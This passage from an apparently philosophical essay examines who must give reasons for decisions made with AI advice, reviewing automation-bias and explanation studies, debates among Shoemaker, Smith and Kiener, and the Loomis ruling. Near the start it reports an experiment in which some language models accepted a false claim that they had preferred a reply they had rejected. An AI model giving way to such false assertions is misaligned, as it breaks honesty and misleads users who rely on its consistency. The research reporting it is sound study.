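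This contrast fits programs like LIME better than it fits language models, which can respond to reasons they have already written. Wu also tested fifteen language models by calmly telling them that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. When Wu removed the reasoning that one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, had written for its choice, it accepted the false claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Its earlier reasons had apparently kept it consistent, but only while they were in the text it was working from. Nobody can reproach the model a month later for going back on them.

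Peters claims only that the reasons people give are sometimes more reliable than machine explanations, especially where other people check for consistency, as they do in courts and hospitals. He doesn't claim that people are always more transparent than machines, and he accepts that they sometimes fail to do what they have committed themselves to, that experts can absorb prejudices along with good habits, and that no experiment has compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

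Even if Peters is right, the commitment comes too late to make Friday's decision Susan's own. He says himself that people can't change the cause of a decision they have already made. If Susan tells the runner-up that potential mattered more than experience, she has given him a reason to expect that it will matter more next time, but he wanted to know about Friday's decision.

Susan also has to act on her commitment. Suppose that a month later the tool's top candidate has long experience and little potential. If she hires him without checking, her reason hasn't guided this decision either. To keep her word, she has to check each ranking against what she told the runner-up and overrule it when they conflict. If she does, her reasons will gradually start to guide her decisions, even though she invented the first one after making the decision.

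The follow-up studies also show how easily people can become committed to something they never wanted. Participants came to prefer a face that an experimenter had picked. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that such preferences can shift within seconds. Mistakenly rejecting a wanted outcome can have a similar effect. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people who had reached the outcome they wanted by an incorrect action confidently rejected it, and this changed their later preferences. Susan could come to share the tool's priorities in the same way, by defending one hire after another. She would then sincerely endorse the weights if someone showed them to her. Step 3 of the argument would count them as her own, though she had acquired them by making excuses for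 the tool.

A simpler reply to the equal opacity argument, at least on the question of ownership, is that two influences can be equally hard to explain and still belong to different people. If Susan reads the CVs herself and has an unexplained preference for specialists, that preference is at least part of how she judges people. The same preference in the tool's weights came from the vendor. Some hidden influences on Susan, such as implicit bias, may not express her values, but her limited knowledge of her own mind doesn't make the vendor's priorities hers.

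### Owning what one cannot justify

Shoemaker and Smith disagree about whether something can be a person's own if she has no reasons to give for it. One of Shoemaker's examples is a man who fears spiders but sincerely believes they aren't dangerous. His fear and belief conflict, and he can't justify having both. Asking him to would be pointless, yet people do hold him responsible for being irrational. Shoemaker concludes that the irrationality is attributable to him although he isn't answerable for it.

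Shoemaker's other main example is the serial killer's mother, who still loves her son. Unlike her height, her love affects what she does, and others may admire or pity her for it. He thinks this is enough to make her love a matter of responsibility, even though asking her to justify it would be pointless.

Smith answers that the man who fears spiders is responsible for two attitudes, his fear and his belief, and can be asked to defend either. In her view, his irrationality consists only in having both. She compares this to racism. If someone is responsible for his contempt for Black people and his refusal to hire them, it makes little sense to ask whether he is also responsible for being a racist.

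Smith thinks the mother does have reasons for her love, namely the years she and her son spent together. A woman who had given her son up for adoption at birth and never heard from him again would probably not feel the same love. But Smith admits that she can't prove that every emotional attachment has reasons behind it, and that swapping examples won't settle the dispute.

Smith therefore adds an argument that doesn't depend on the mother. If people were responsible for whatever explains their conduct, they would be responsible for mental illness. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can explain much of what someone does, but nobody calls a woman a coward because a fear of contamination keeps her at home. Smith thinks this is because people don't regard the woman as answerable for her fear. In Smith's view, criticising someone's character always implies that they could be asked to justify themselves,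 so answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

This argument shows that Shoemaker needs a narrower account of which traits belong to a person, but not quite that answerability must be what narrows it. One could say instead that the illness isn't part of who the woman is, but it would then be hard to explain why the mother's helpless love is part of who she is.

If Shoemaker is right, a decision can be Susan's even though she can't justify it, which fits the version of her who goes by feel. His examples make the guarantee less plausible, but they don't refute it, since it doesn't cover people without reasons. If owning a decision and being able to give reasons for it are separate, we need an explanation of why the ability to give reasons would always bring ownership with it, and the case of the blind follower suggests that it doesn't.

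If Smith is right, answerability in her sense guarantees attributability, because people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgement. But by answerability she means being open to the demand for reasons, and Susan is equally open to that demand whether she has an excellent answer or none. If she followed the ranking blindly, she still judged that it was worth following, and she is answerable for that judgement whether or not she can justify the decision. She is not answerable for judging that the winner's potential outweighed ten years of experience, because she did not make that judgement.

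Smith's view also gives an employer a reason not to rely on what recruiters say about their decisions. Smith holds that a person can sincerely believe in equality and still find herself treating a candidate's race as a reason not to hire him. His race then counts for something in her judgement, whatever she says. A recruiter like this might give the candidate a good justification, such as his lack of a qualification, and believe it. The decision would still be hers, but her justification would not reflect the values behind it.

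Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, defends Smith by pointing out that people can respond to a demand for reasons without having any. In his example, a petty thief says he just felt like it. The thief has no justification, but he accepts that the question is fair, and he can still disavow the theft by admitting it was wrong. For Hubbs, being answerable means having to defend or disavow what one did. The blind follower could do some of each by telling the runner-up that the winner was the better candidate and admitting that she hadn't compared the two until he wrote.

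## What happens when people have to justify decisions made with AI advice?

Recruiters who expect to defend their decisions might weigh candidates more carefully. Asking for a defense would then be worthwhile, even though the employer may not be able to tell from the answers who really weighed the candidates. Psychologists have tested this idea with several kinds of automated advice. In their studies, "accountable" people are usually those who expect to explain and justify what they do, and *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, defines the word this way. This is closer to Zeiser's notion of answerability than to being a target of blame.

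### Checking an aid that makes mistakes

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the best-known experiment, which is about flying. It studied two kinds of mistake that people make with automated aids. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't report it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction when better evidence contradicts it. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors.

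An earlier study shows how common the errors are when nobody has to justify anything. Skitka, in *Automation*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target, watched a map and responded to gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. On six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while those without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them. They did this although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. (The aid was still worth having, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, against 84 for the others.)

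In the cockpit, a student who worried about having to justify herself could look at a gauge and see that the aid was wrong. Herbert can reread April's application, but it may not show whether the hiring tool was right to leave her out. Expecting to justify a decision can make people check more carefully, but that helps only if they have information that could reveal a mistake.

Accountability also seems to work less well on professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students. But the feeling may not be what prevents the errors, because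 the experimenters didn't assign anyone to feel accountable. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* is more encouraging. Fifty-two students identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Much of this research is old, and the aids it tested are simpler than current AI tools. An experiment due to run until December 2027, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, varies people's accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors separately from their trust in the tool.

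### Justifying the procedure or the result

Susan's company could ask her to justify how she chose a candidate, or judge her by how well the candidate turned out. *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity* calls these process accountability and outcome accountability. Many researchers prefer process accountability because results often depend on things people can't control. If Susan's new hire leaves after a month to look after a sick parent, that doesn't show whether she chose well. However, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) describes the research on which kind produces better work as scant and inconclusive.

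Process accountability may do very little. In two experiments without AI, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) made people justify how they had reached their judgements on randomly selected trials. Participants were no more accurate on those trials and didn't reach their judgements differently, but they were less confident. Lower confidence might help someone who trusts herself too much, but it could also make a recruiter readier to accept an AI tool's judgement over her own.

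Outcome accountability also has problems. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, a study of applicant screening without AI, some participants were accountable for making fair selections and others for which groups they selected. Both kinds of accountability prevented discrimination against women and African-American applicants, but participants who were accountable for the groups they selected became biased against white men and felt less trusted. Their supervisors would have accepted the results, but the participants could not have justified them to the white men they had disadvantaged.

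Something similar could happen with an AI tool. If Susan knows that her boss paid a lot for the tool and believes in it, the easiest decision to defend is the one it recommends. Having to justify herself would then make her more likely to follow the recommendation, whether or not it was right. The effect depends on who will hear the justification, and the runner-up would be a more demanding listener than the boss.

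### Writing down reasons for accepting advice

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested the effect of requiring a written justification. Students on a data science course at a US university wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers designed four of the suggestions to be bad. One offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed the wrong structure for a proposal. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

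Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the good ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be chance. If accepting a good suggestion and rejecting a bad one both count as correct, the share of correct decisions rose from 58% to about 72%. Clicking on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help by itself. About 31% of the students who did only that accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a third group who could accept everything at once and about 16% of those who had to write reasons.

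This is the best evidence that asking for reasons can improve how people use AI advice, but the benefit depends on how often the advice is bad. If only one suggestion in twenty were bad and students behaved as they did in the experiment, writing reasons would prevent about 1.2 bad acceptances per hundred suggestions (24% of five). Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for the eight suggestions was about five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without. At that rate, writing reasons for a hundred suggestions would take over half an hour longer and prevent roughly one mistake. The extra time is worth spending to avoid a wrong cancer drug, but not to avoid a badly placed paragraph.

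Tao and colleagues also can't tell whether the reasons made the difference. Writing them took extra time, and being asked for them may have warned students that something was wrong with the suggestions. But students didn't reject more of the good suggestions, as they should have if they had merely become suspicious.

### Whether the written reasons were any good

The students' decisions improved more than their reasons did. When asked to justify accepting bad suggestions, students mostly wrote vague approval, such as "worth adding", or relied on a rule of thumb, such as "extra evidence always nice". Some repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion itself.

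Many of the students who rejected bad suggestions also had poor reasons. The most common reason for rejecting the made-up theory was that it contradicted the student's argument or was irrelevant to it. Of the 24 students who gave this reason, 18 gave no other and didn't notice that the theory was fabricated or misrepresented. One asked why anyone would propose evidence against their own side. Contradicting the student's argument is a bad reason to reject a theory, since a good proposal should address evidence against it, and a student who reasons this way will also reject sound advice. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory was factually wrong. A few students wrote "Not really necessary" about every bad suggestion.

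Herbert's tool might warn him, falsely, that April has been dismissed from two jobs. If he rejects the warning because he has already decided that he likes her, April benefits, but he would have had the same reason to reject a true warning. His decision would still count as correct in an experiment that measures only accuracy. Most of the research on justification is limited in this way, because it counts errors and doesn't assess reasons. Tao and colleagues did read students' reasons, but only those about bad suggestions, so it remains unclear how well the students could defend accepting good ones.

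### Deciding first, and being paid to be right

Another way to make people think is to have them work on the problem before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues had mixed results with this. So did a more recent study, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same face. One version showed the advice only if participants asked for it, and another showed it only if their own decision conflicted with the AI system's. No version significantly improved overall performance compared with showing the advice from the start.

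The results for people who could ask for advice help explain why. When they asked, they were more likely to follow the advice, right or wrong, than people who saw it automatically. This is probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they did better on the faces the system got wrong, but worse on those it got right. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Organisations can also change what people gain from being careful. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because of their incentives, and reports that different incentives reduced this overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. A recruiter whose bonus depends on the number of jobs she fills has little reason to spend time questioning an AI's ranking of candidates, even if she must write a sentence defending it.

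Rewarding accuracy doesn't make people much more willing to admit ignorance. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with more than 800 participants, AI advice reduced how often people answered "I don't know" by about 30 percentage points and lowered their accuracy by 17 points. When accuracy was rewarded, the loss of accuracy shrank to 11 points, but advice reduced "I don't know" answers by just as much. A person justifying a decision honestly sometimes has to say that she doesn't know why one candidate is better than another, and people who have just seen a confident recommendation seem less willing to say so.

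### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

If a tool explains its advice, a person who follows it has more to say when asked to justify her decision. That is useful only if the explanation also helps her notice when the advice is wrong, and most of the recent experiments show little evidence that it does.

In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, novices and more experienced participants assessed job applicants with advice that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made their decisions worse, even when it came with an explanation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added analyses written by a language model to an AI system's predictions about people's incomes and reoffending. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy, how often people followed wrong predictions, or how often they ignored right ones.

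In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased "appropriate reliance", which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. But the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because they had about the same effect on how often people followed each.

To see how both things can be true, suppose that a tool is right 80% of the time, and that explanations make people follow it in 80% of cases instead of 70%, regardless of whether it is right:

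| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56% | 64% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 6% | 4% |
| Appropriate reliance (total) | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong advice followed | 14% | 16% |

Reliance has become more appropriate on average, although people now accept more wrong advice and are no better at recognising it. They would have done even better by following the tool every time. (In the actual experiment, explanations didn't measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice.)

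In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied how explanations affect people's sense of responsibility. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. After each judgment, participants saw a prediction from an AI system that the researchers had set to be right half the time, and could change their answer. About half the participants also saw an explanation made with SHAP. On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once in the twelve tasks, and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so consulting the system made their answers slightly less accurate.

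Participants who found the system transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with those attitudes followed more wrong advice. When the analysis controlled for both attitudes, participants who found the system transparent were less likely to follow wrong advice, but this effect was smaller than the one through trust and responsibility. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage the overreliance they are supposed to prevent.

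I would not put much weight on this causal account. Participants answered questions about trust and responsibility after the tasks, so some may have attributed more responsibility to the system because they had already followed it. The researchers randomized only the explanation, and its direct correlation with harmful changes was about 0.1, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200.

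The evidence that reasons make advice more persuasive is clearer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people made moral decisions after seeing recommendations from an AI model. Recommendations without reasoning had little influence, but when the model gave its reasoning, people conformed to it about as much as they did to a majority of other people. Participants who saw only the answers tended to dismiss the model as a "soulless machine", while those who saw its reasoning thought it rational and unbiased. They were right to be influenced by the reasoning if it was good, but these results don't show whether it was good or merely fluent.

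None of these experiments measured how much explanations helped people defend wrong decisions, but the students who repeated the promises in a bad suggestion show how this could happen. A doctor with a well-written explanation may give her patient a much better-sounding answer than "the system advised it" without having thought any more about his case.

### What observers expect from people and their tools

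People affected by a decision may want reasons even when they don't want to blame anyone. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) measured these attitudes separately in two online experiments with about 200 Americans each. Each participant read eight descriptions of bail cases based on real defendants in Florida. In the first experiment, either an AI program or an experienced human judge advised the judge who decided. In the second, the program or a human judge made the decision alone. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about eight kinds of responsibility, from −3 to 3.

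Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the advice or decision. Blame and liability got the lowest ratings. Ratings of blame tended to rise and fall with ratings of causal responsibility, praise and liability, while four ratings about tasks and authority formed a second group. The demand for a justification belonged to neither. This suggests that ordinary people, like Zeiser, distinguish between having to give reasons and deserving blame.

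Participants expected nearly as much justification from the program as from a person. It scored 0.17 points lower than a human when it was an adviser, and there was no significant difference when it was the decision-maker. Perhaps participants thought a program could owe someone reasons, or perhaps they only meant that somebody should be able to explain what it did. The first experiment also didn't measure how much justification they expected from the person who matters most here, a judge who had relied on a program. The judge always followed the advice, but participants rated only the adviser.

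No one showed participants a justification and asked whether it was good enough. Someone can strongly agree that a judge should give reasons and still be satisfied with bad ones. To find out whether the reasons people give are good, researchers would have to check them against the facts of the case. It would also be worth asking the defendant what he thought of them.

Studies of responsibility for medical decisions mostly ask about blame or about moral responsibility in general. Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, asked 1,653 people in Germany about a doctor who examines an image of a patient's breast for a tumour, with advice from either an AI system or a colleague. The advice could be right or wrong, and the doctor could follow or overrule it. Respondents rated everyone's moral responsibility from 0 to 6. Averaged over all the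 cases, the scores were:

| | Advice from an AI system | Advice from a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5.22 | 5.02 |
| Adviser | 1.78 | 3.49 |
| Hospital management | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| Developers of the system, or the colleague's instructors | 2.63 | 1.86 |

Krügel and colleagues emphasise that the humans involved got less responsibility in total when the advice came from an AI system. After a wrong diagnosis, for example, their scores added up to 13.70, compared with 15.77 when a human colleague gave the advice. But the total for AI advice covers one fewer person, because the machine replaced the colleague. The doctor, the managers and the people behind the adviser all got more responsibility when the advice came from AI. Patients are therefore unlikely to agree with a doctor who hopes that the tool will take on some of her responsibility.

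What people say about responsibility may also differ from what they do about it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let participants give up some of their own money to punish real people who had acted selfishly. They held these people more responsible if they had followed selfish advice from an AI system than from a human, but they punished them equally. In both cases they were more lenient than if there had been no advice at all. So "I was advised to" works as a partial excuse, and works about as well for a machine's advice. (The people in this experiment knew they were being selfish, though, whereas Herbert had no idea that he was discriminating.)

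*In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments from 2026, with 780 participants, on how blame depends on human control. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. In one version a nurse has to authorise the system's decisions, in another the nurse intervenes only when necessary, and in a third nobody has control once the system is running. Participants held the nurse almost equally responsible in the first two versions, although regulators and scholars treat the distinction between them as important. Removing the nurse's control made a very large difference to how responsible participants held the nurse.

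The second experiment also varied whether the system met two conditions that philosophers have proposed for meaningful human control. The system has to respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour has to be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and where it is likely to fail. When the system didn't meet these conditions, participants put more of the blame on the hospital's IT staff and board, but held the nurse just as responsible as when it did. This fits badly with Baum and colleagues' argument that someone who can't know what is wrong with a recommendation is often not to blame for following it. The experiment didn't test that argument directly, because the person who understands the system need not be the nurse. Even so, hospitals can't count on the public to excuse their staff because a tool was badly designed.

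## Who must answer when the person deciding cannot give reasons?

Herbert dropped April from his shortlist because a hiring tool left her out. He owes her an answer but doesn't have one. The tool's developers might be able to work out what lowered her ranking, but she has never dealt with them, and they may think they owe her nothing. If April can't get reasons from Herbert, she needs to know who else has to answer her and for what.

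On Smith's account, Herbert is answerable for deciding to follow the tool, but not obviously for the discrimination against April, because he never judged that her race should count against her. The developers may not have judged that either, so perhaps nobody has to answer for what she most wants to complain about.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people can owe an answer for harm they didn't intend and couldn't have foreseen. He calls this "strict moral answerability". A person is strictly answerable for harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong.

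His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. He was driving carefully, so he isn't to blame. But everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people, and he hit someone, so he owes the child's parents an answer. They can ask him what happened and what precautions he took, and ask him to acknowledge his part. Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement and gives him no grounds to drive differently in future.

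Kiener supports his view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so Kiener asks what the next best thing would be for him. By answering the parents, the driver shows that he takes their claim on him seriously. He clearly mustn't shrug and call it bad luck, which would insult them on top of their loss.

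Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. One could agree that the driver should speak to the parents but think he owes them this out of decency, even if he isn't responsible for the death. But decency doesn't explain very well why the parents should hear from him in particular, when a kind witness could tell them the same facts.

Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law, under which a court can punish someone or make her pay even if she took every precaution. A driver who is only strictly answerable must still account for what he did, but he can avoid blame by showing that he was careful.

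Applied to Herbert, this fills the gap that Smith's account left. Kiener thinks that everyone who develops or uses a hiring tool has an obligation to guard against discrimination. Herbert contributed to it by following the recommendation, so he has to answer for it even if he had every reason to trust the tool. (Baum and colleagues deny that he is responsible for the discrimination, but they are concerned with blame, so the two views are compatible.)

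However, the answer that Kiener requires may be very short. He thinks the driver could say something like "I did my best, but I failed", if it is already clear that he wasn't at fault. That may be enough for an accident, because the driver didn't decide to hit the child and so has no reasons to give. But Herbert did decide that April should be off the list. If he tells her that he did his best, she learns that he meant no harm, but not what counted against her. Strict answerability shows that Herbert owes April an answer for the discrimination, but not how he can justify her rejection.

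It also applies only to harms that someone had an obligation to guard against. If the tool rejected April for a real weakness in her application, it isn't clear that Herbert has harmed her in this sense. He still has to answer for the decision, but only because he made it.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks there is too much responsibility when AI is involved, not too little, as discussions of the subject often assume. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. The software sometimes treats a brief gap in fog as clear conditions. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither Carol nor Dan was careless.

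Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, and that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. A small contribution might make someone's duty to answer less pressing, but it doesn't remove it. The same goes for the testers, the designers of the warning lights and the officials who approved the car. For April, the list would include the people who chose the training data, the watchdog that accredited the tool, the executive who bought it and Herbert. It wouldn't include a second manager who would have rejected April if Herbert had kept her, since that manager's opinion had no effect.

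Kiener argues that there are too many answerable people for anyone to hold them all to account, and that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone could resolve this dilemma by volunteering to answer. If the executive who bought the tool declares that she will answer for it, April can question her without treating her unfairly.

Singling people out seems less unjust if they only have to answer. Carol could fairly complain if a court made her pay for the crash and Dan paid nothing, but if the injured passenger asks only her for an explanation, she faces only an awkward conversation. There are also good reasons to ask some people first, and Kiener himself accepts that it may be appropriate to start with those who contributed most. April could start with the company, because it made the decision, chose the tool and can ask the vendor questions that the vendor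 would ignore if she asked them.

Another problem is that, with so many people involved, each may be able to answer for only a small part of what happened. The developer can describe the training data but has never heard of April. The executive can explain why the company wanted the tool but not how it ranks people. April could talk to all of them and still not find out why she lost.

### Whether anybody can answer properly

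Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in cases like this. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that change their own rules as they learn. He argued that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer and frightens healthy people with false alarms. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls this position fatalist and contrasts it with the deflationist view that existing institutions can cope with any remaining uncertainty.

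Matthias's argument is weaker when a human makes the final decision. A doctor can't control how the system learned, but she can decide whether to tell the patient that he has cancer. Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee a proper answer, though. *The Decision No One Authored*, a 2026 preprint, argues that an "answerability gap" can remain even if an organisation can trace every outcome to somebody. The person who signed may never have judged for herself what should count in the decision, and holding her responsible for that would make her a scapegoat. On this view, the gap isn't inevitable, because someone could have made the missing judgement. If Susan had decided how much experience should count, and had done so before seeing the ranking, there would have been no gap.

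Some people who sign decisions aren't free to use their own judgement. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls this "nominal responsibility", where someone is responsible on paper but has no real authority to intervene. If the company disciplines managers who overrule its tool, Herbert's signature doesn't mean much. He can tell April that he had no choice, and she should then ask who set the rule.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, show how such arrangements can hide responsibility, which they call "agency laundering". In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish an unpopular subject and has the power to do it. To avoid a row, the head appoints a committee of people who all want it gone, then tells the subject's defenders that the committee decided. The committee looked neutral and did help to cause the result. But colleagues now ask the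 head only about setting up the committee, and the real reasons for abolishing the subject never come up. If the head had delegated the decision out of a genuine commitment to democracy, there would be nothing to hide, and explaining the delegation would be enough.

Rubel and colleagues argue that the Houston school district did something similar with EVAAS, a program it used to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the program by pointing out that it reliably measured students' progress, but that is different from measuring how much a teacher contributed to it. In 2014 the American Statistical Association noted that most studies found teachers had only a small effect on the test scores that such programs use. Teachers who lost their jobs for being "ineffective" therefore got a faulty explanation, and the program drew attention away from the district's decision to judge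 them by it.

The idea of a responsibility gap can become an excuse. Rubel and colleagues imagine a company whose robot toy injures a child. If the company replies that machine learning is unpredictable, it avoids explaining why it sold an unpredictable toy heavy enough to knock a toddler over. They leave open whether genuine gaps exist. They also point out that a company can deflect blame onto a person as well as a machine. Herbert's employer could say that a manager made the final decision, and leave him to answer April's questions about a tool he neither chose nor understood.

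### Blame for having no reasons

Zeiser thinks that someone who relies on a tool carelessly may deserve blame because she has no reasons to give. This fits Babushkina's claim that people who decide with AI must judge whether its output is a good reason. A doctor who prescribes a drug on an AI program's recommendation, without asking whether anyone has tested the program, has failed to do this even if the drug works.

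But not everyone who lacks reasons is careless. Suppose two recruiters reject April on a tool's advice, and neither can tell her why it ranked her low. The first asked for evidence that the tool was reliable, and got it. The second used it because it came free with the payroll software. Both owe April reasons they don't have, but only the second seems to blame for lacking them, because he relied on a tool he knew nothing about.

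This suggests that the demand for an answer should come before any blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people who oversee AI agents must answer first, and that blame remains possible only if they can neither justify nor excuse what they did. The first recruiter can't justify rejecting April, but his enquiries excuse him. The second has no justification and no excuse. Kiener also treats blame as an open question until people have answered. He even doubts that we would need blame if people reliably answered for the harm they cause, except where their answers reveal a fault. That seems optimistic, since a recruiter who risks only an awkward conversation has less reason to be careful than one who risks her job.

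An employer can also make it impossible for a recruiter to have reasons for her decisions. If a company gives her three hours for 200 applications, she has 54 seconds for each. She may follow the ranking without reading much, but it would be odd to blame her and not the person who set her schedule. She would deserve some blame if she had told her boss that 54 seconds was enough.

Schmidt, in *That wasn't me!*, doubts that we can easily hold developers or operators responsible even indirectly. Developers may have tested the tool as well as anyone could.

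As tools improve, the argument from carelessness will apply to fewer people. *The Decision No One Authored* points out that a tool's good record makes it rational to defer to the tool and weakens the urge to check it. A recruiter who follows a well-tested tool isn't careless, but she may know no more about why it rejected a candidate than someone who follows a bad one.

### What employers and developers can answer for

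In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk separates five things that someone might have to justify about a decision system: the decision in an individual case, the rule that produced it, the system's goal, the way its developers trained it to meet that goal, and its effects on society. April asked Herbert about the decision in her own case, which is the hardest of the five to justify when the tool is opaque. The other four are often easier to justify, but that is mostly the job of people other than Herbert.

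If the tool predicts which managers will stay for three years, the company should be able to say why it wants managers who do. It can't refer April to the vendor for that explanation, because no fact about the software makes staying for three years important. The vendor can say which past employees the training data described and how often the tool was wrong about Black women. If the company has kept records, it can say whom the tool tends to exclude. Herbert had no say in any of this, so he is the wrong person to defend it, but he can be asked why he went along with it.

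Pamuk, writing about governments, wants officials to concentrate on the system's goal, training and effects. Her best example is the formula the British government used to award A-level grades after the pandemic stopped students from taking their exams. The formula relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. People understood the explanation and were furious. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department left their posts.

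The government's answer worked in that the public could judge it and reject it. It would have been much less useful to a student who wanted to know why she got a C. She could have found out that her school's past results had lowered her grade, but that is a fact about other students. Pamuk accepts that a justification of the whole system may leave unclear how one person's data led to her result.

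Whether an institution's answer can replace the decider's therefore depends on what the person affected is asking. If April wants to know why the company judges people by how long they stay in jobs, its answer is better than Herbert's. If she wants to know what counted against her, it doesn't matter much who tells her, as long as somebody can find out. The vendor might establish that her short jobs lowered her ranking, and the personnel department could tell her this and explain why the company cares about it. April could then reply that two of those jobs were fixed-term contracts. But if she wants to know whether anyone considered her application properly, only Herbert can answer, because he made the decision.

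Even if the answers exist, they may not reach the person who needs them. Hatherall (2023), in *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems Answerability*, describes gaps within organisations that stop responsible people from answering for their AI systems, and a prototype "mediator" program to help bridge them. A simpler measure would be for the company to require, before buying a tool, that the vendor help answer complaints. If the vendor replies that nobody could explain an individual ranking, the company will have to answer for buying the tool despite knowing this.

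### A judge's independent reasons

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes for which legal systems require reasons: to make decisions better and fairer, to help people challenge them, to respect the people on both sides as agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Reasons serve most of these purposes by influencing the human who decides. A judge who expects to give reasons, for example, may decide more carefully. A machine-generated explanation restrains nobody in this way, but it can still make people more willing to accept the result, which worries Wasserman Rozen and colleagues. They are mainly concerned with machines that replace human decision-makers. Where a human still decides, a legal duty to give reasons can influence her, provided the reasons must be her own and not the tool's.

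The Wisconsin Supreme Court imposed something like this in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, in which he denied taking part. The COMPAS program rated him a high risk of reoffending, and the trial judge mentioned this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret and he couldn't challenge its accuracy.

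The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the score hadn't determined the outcome. The judge had also relied on Loomis's conduct and his record under earlier supervision, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court required judges who use such scores to state other factors that independently support the sentence. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. Reports containing COMPAS scores must warn judges about the program's limitations, including the secrecy of its method.

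*Loomis* therefore requires judges to justify their decisions, but not to explain how the tool reached its score. Rubel and colleagues approve, because the ruling makes trial judges answer for their sentences and stops them from hiding behind the program. They also mention that a judge might choose the sentence the score suggested and then give other reasons for it. An appeal court would find this as hard to detect as Susan's employer would.

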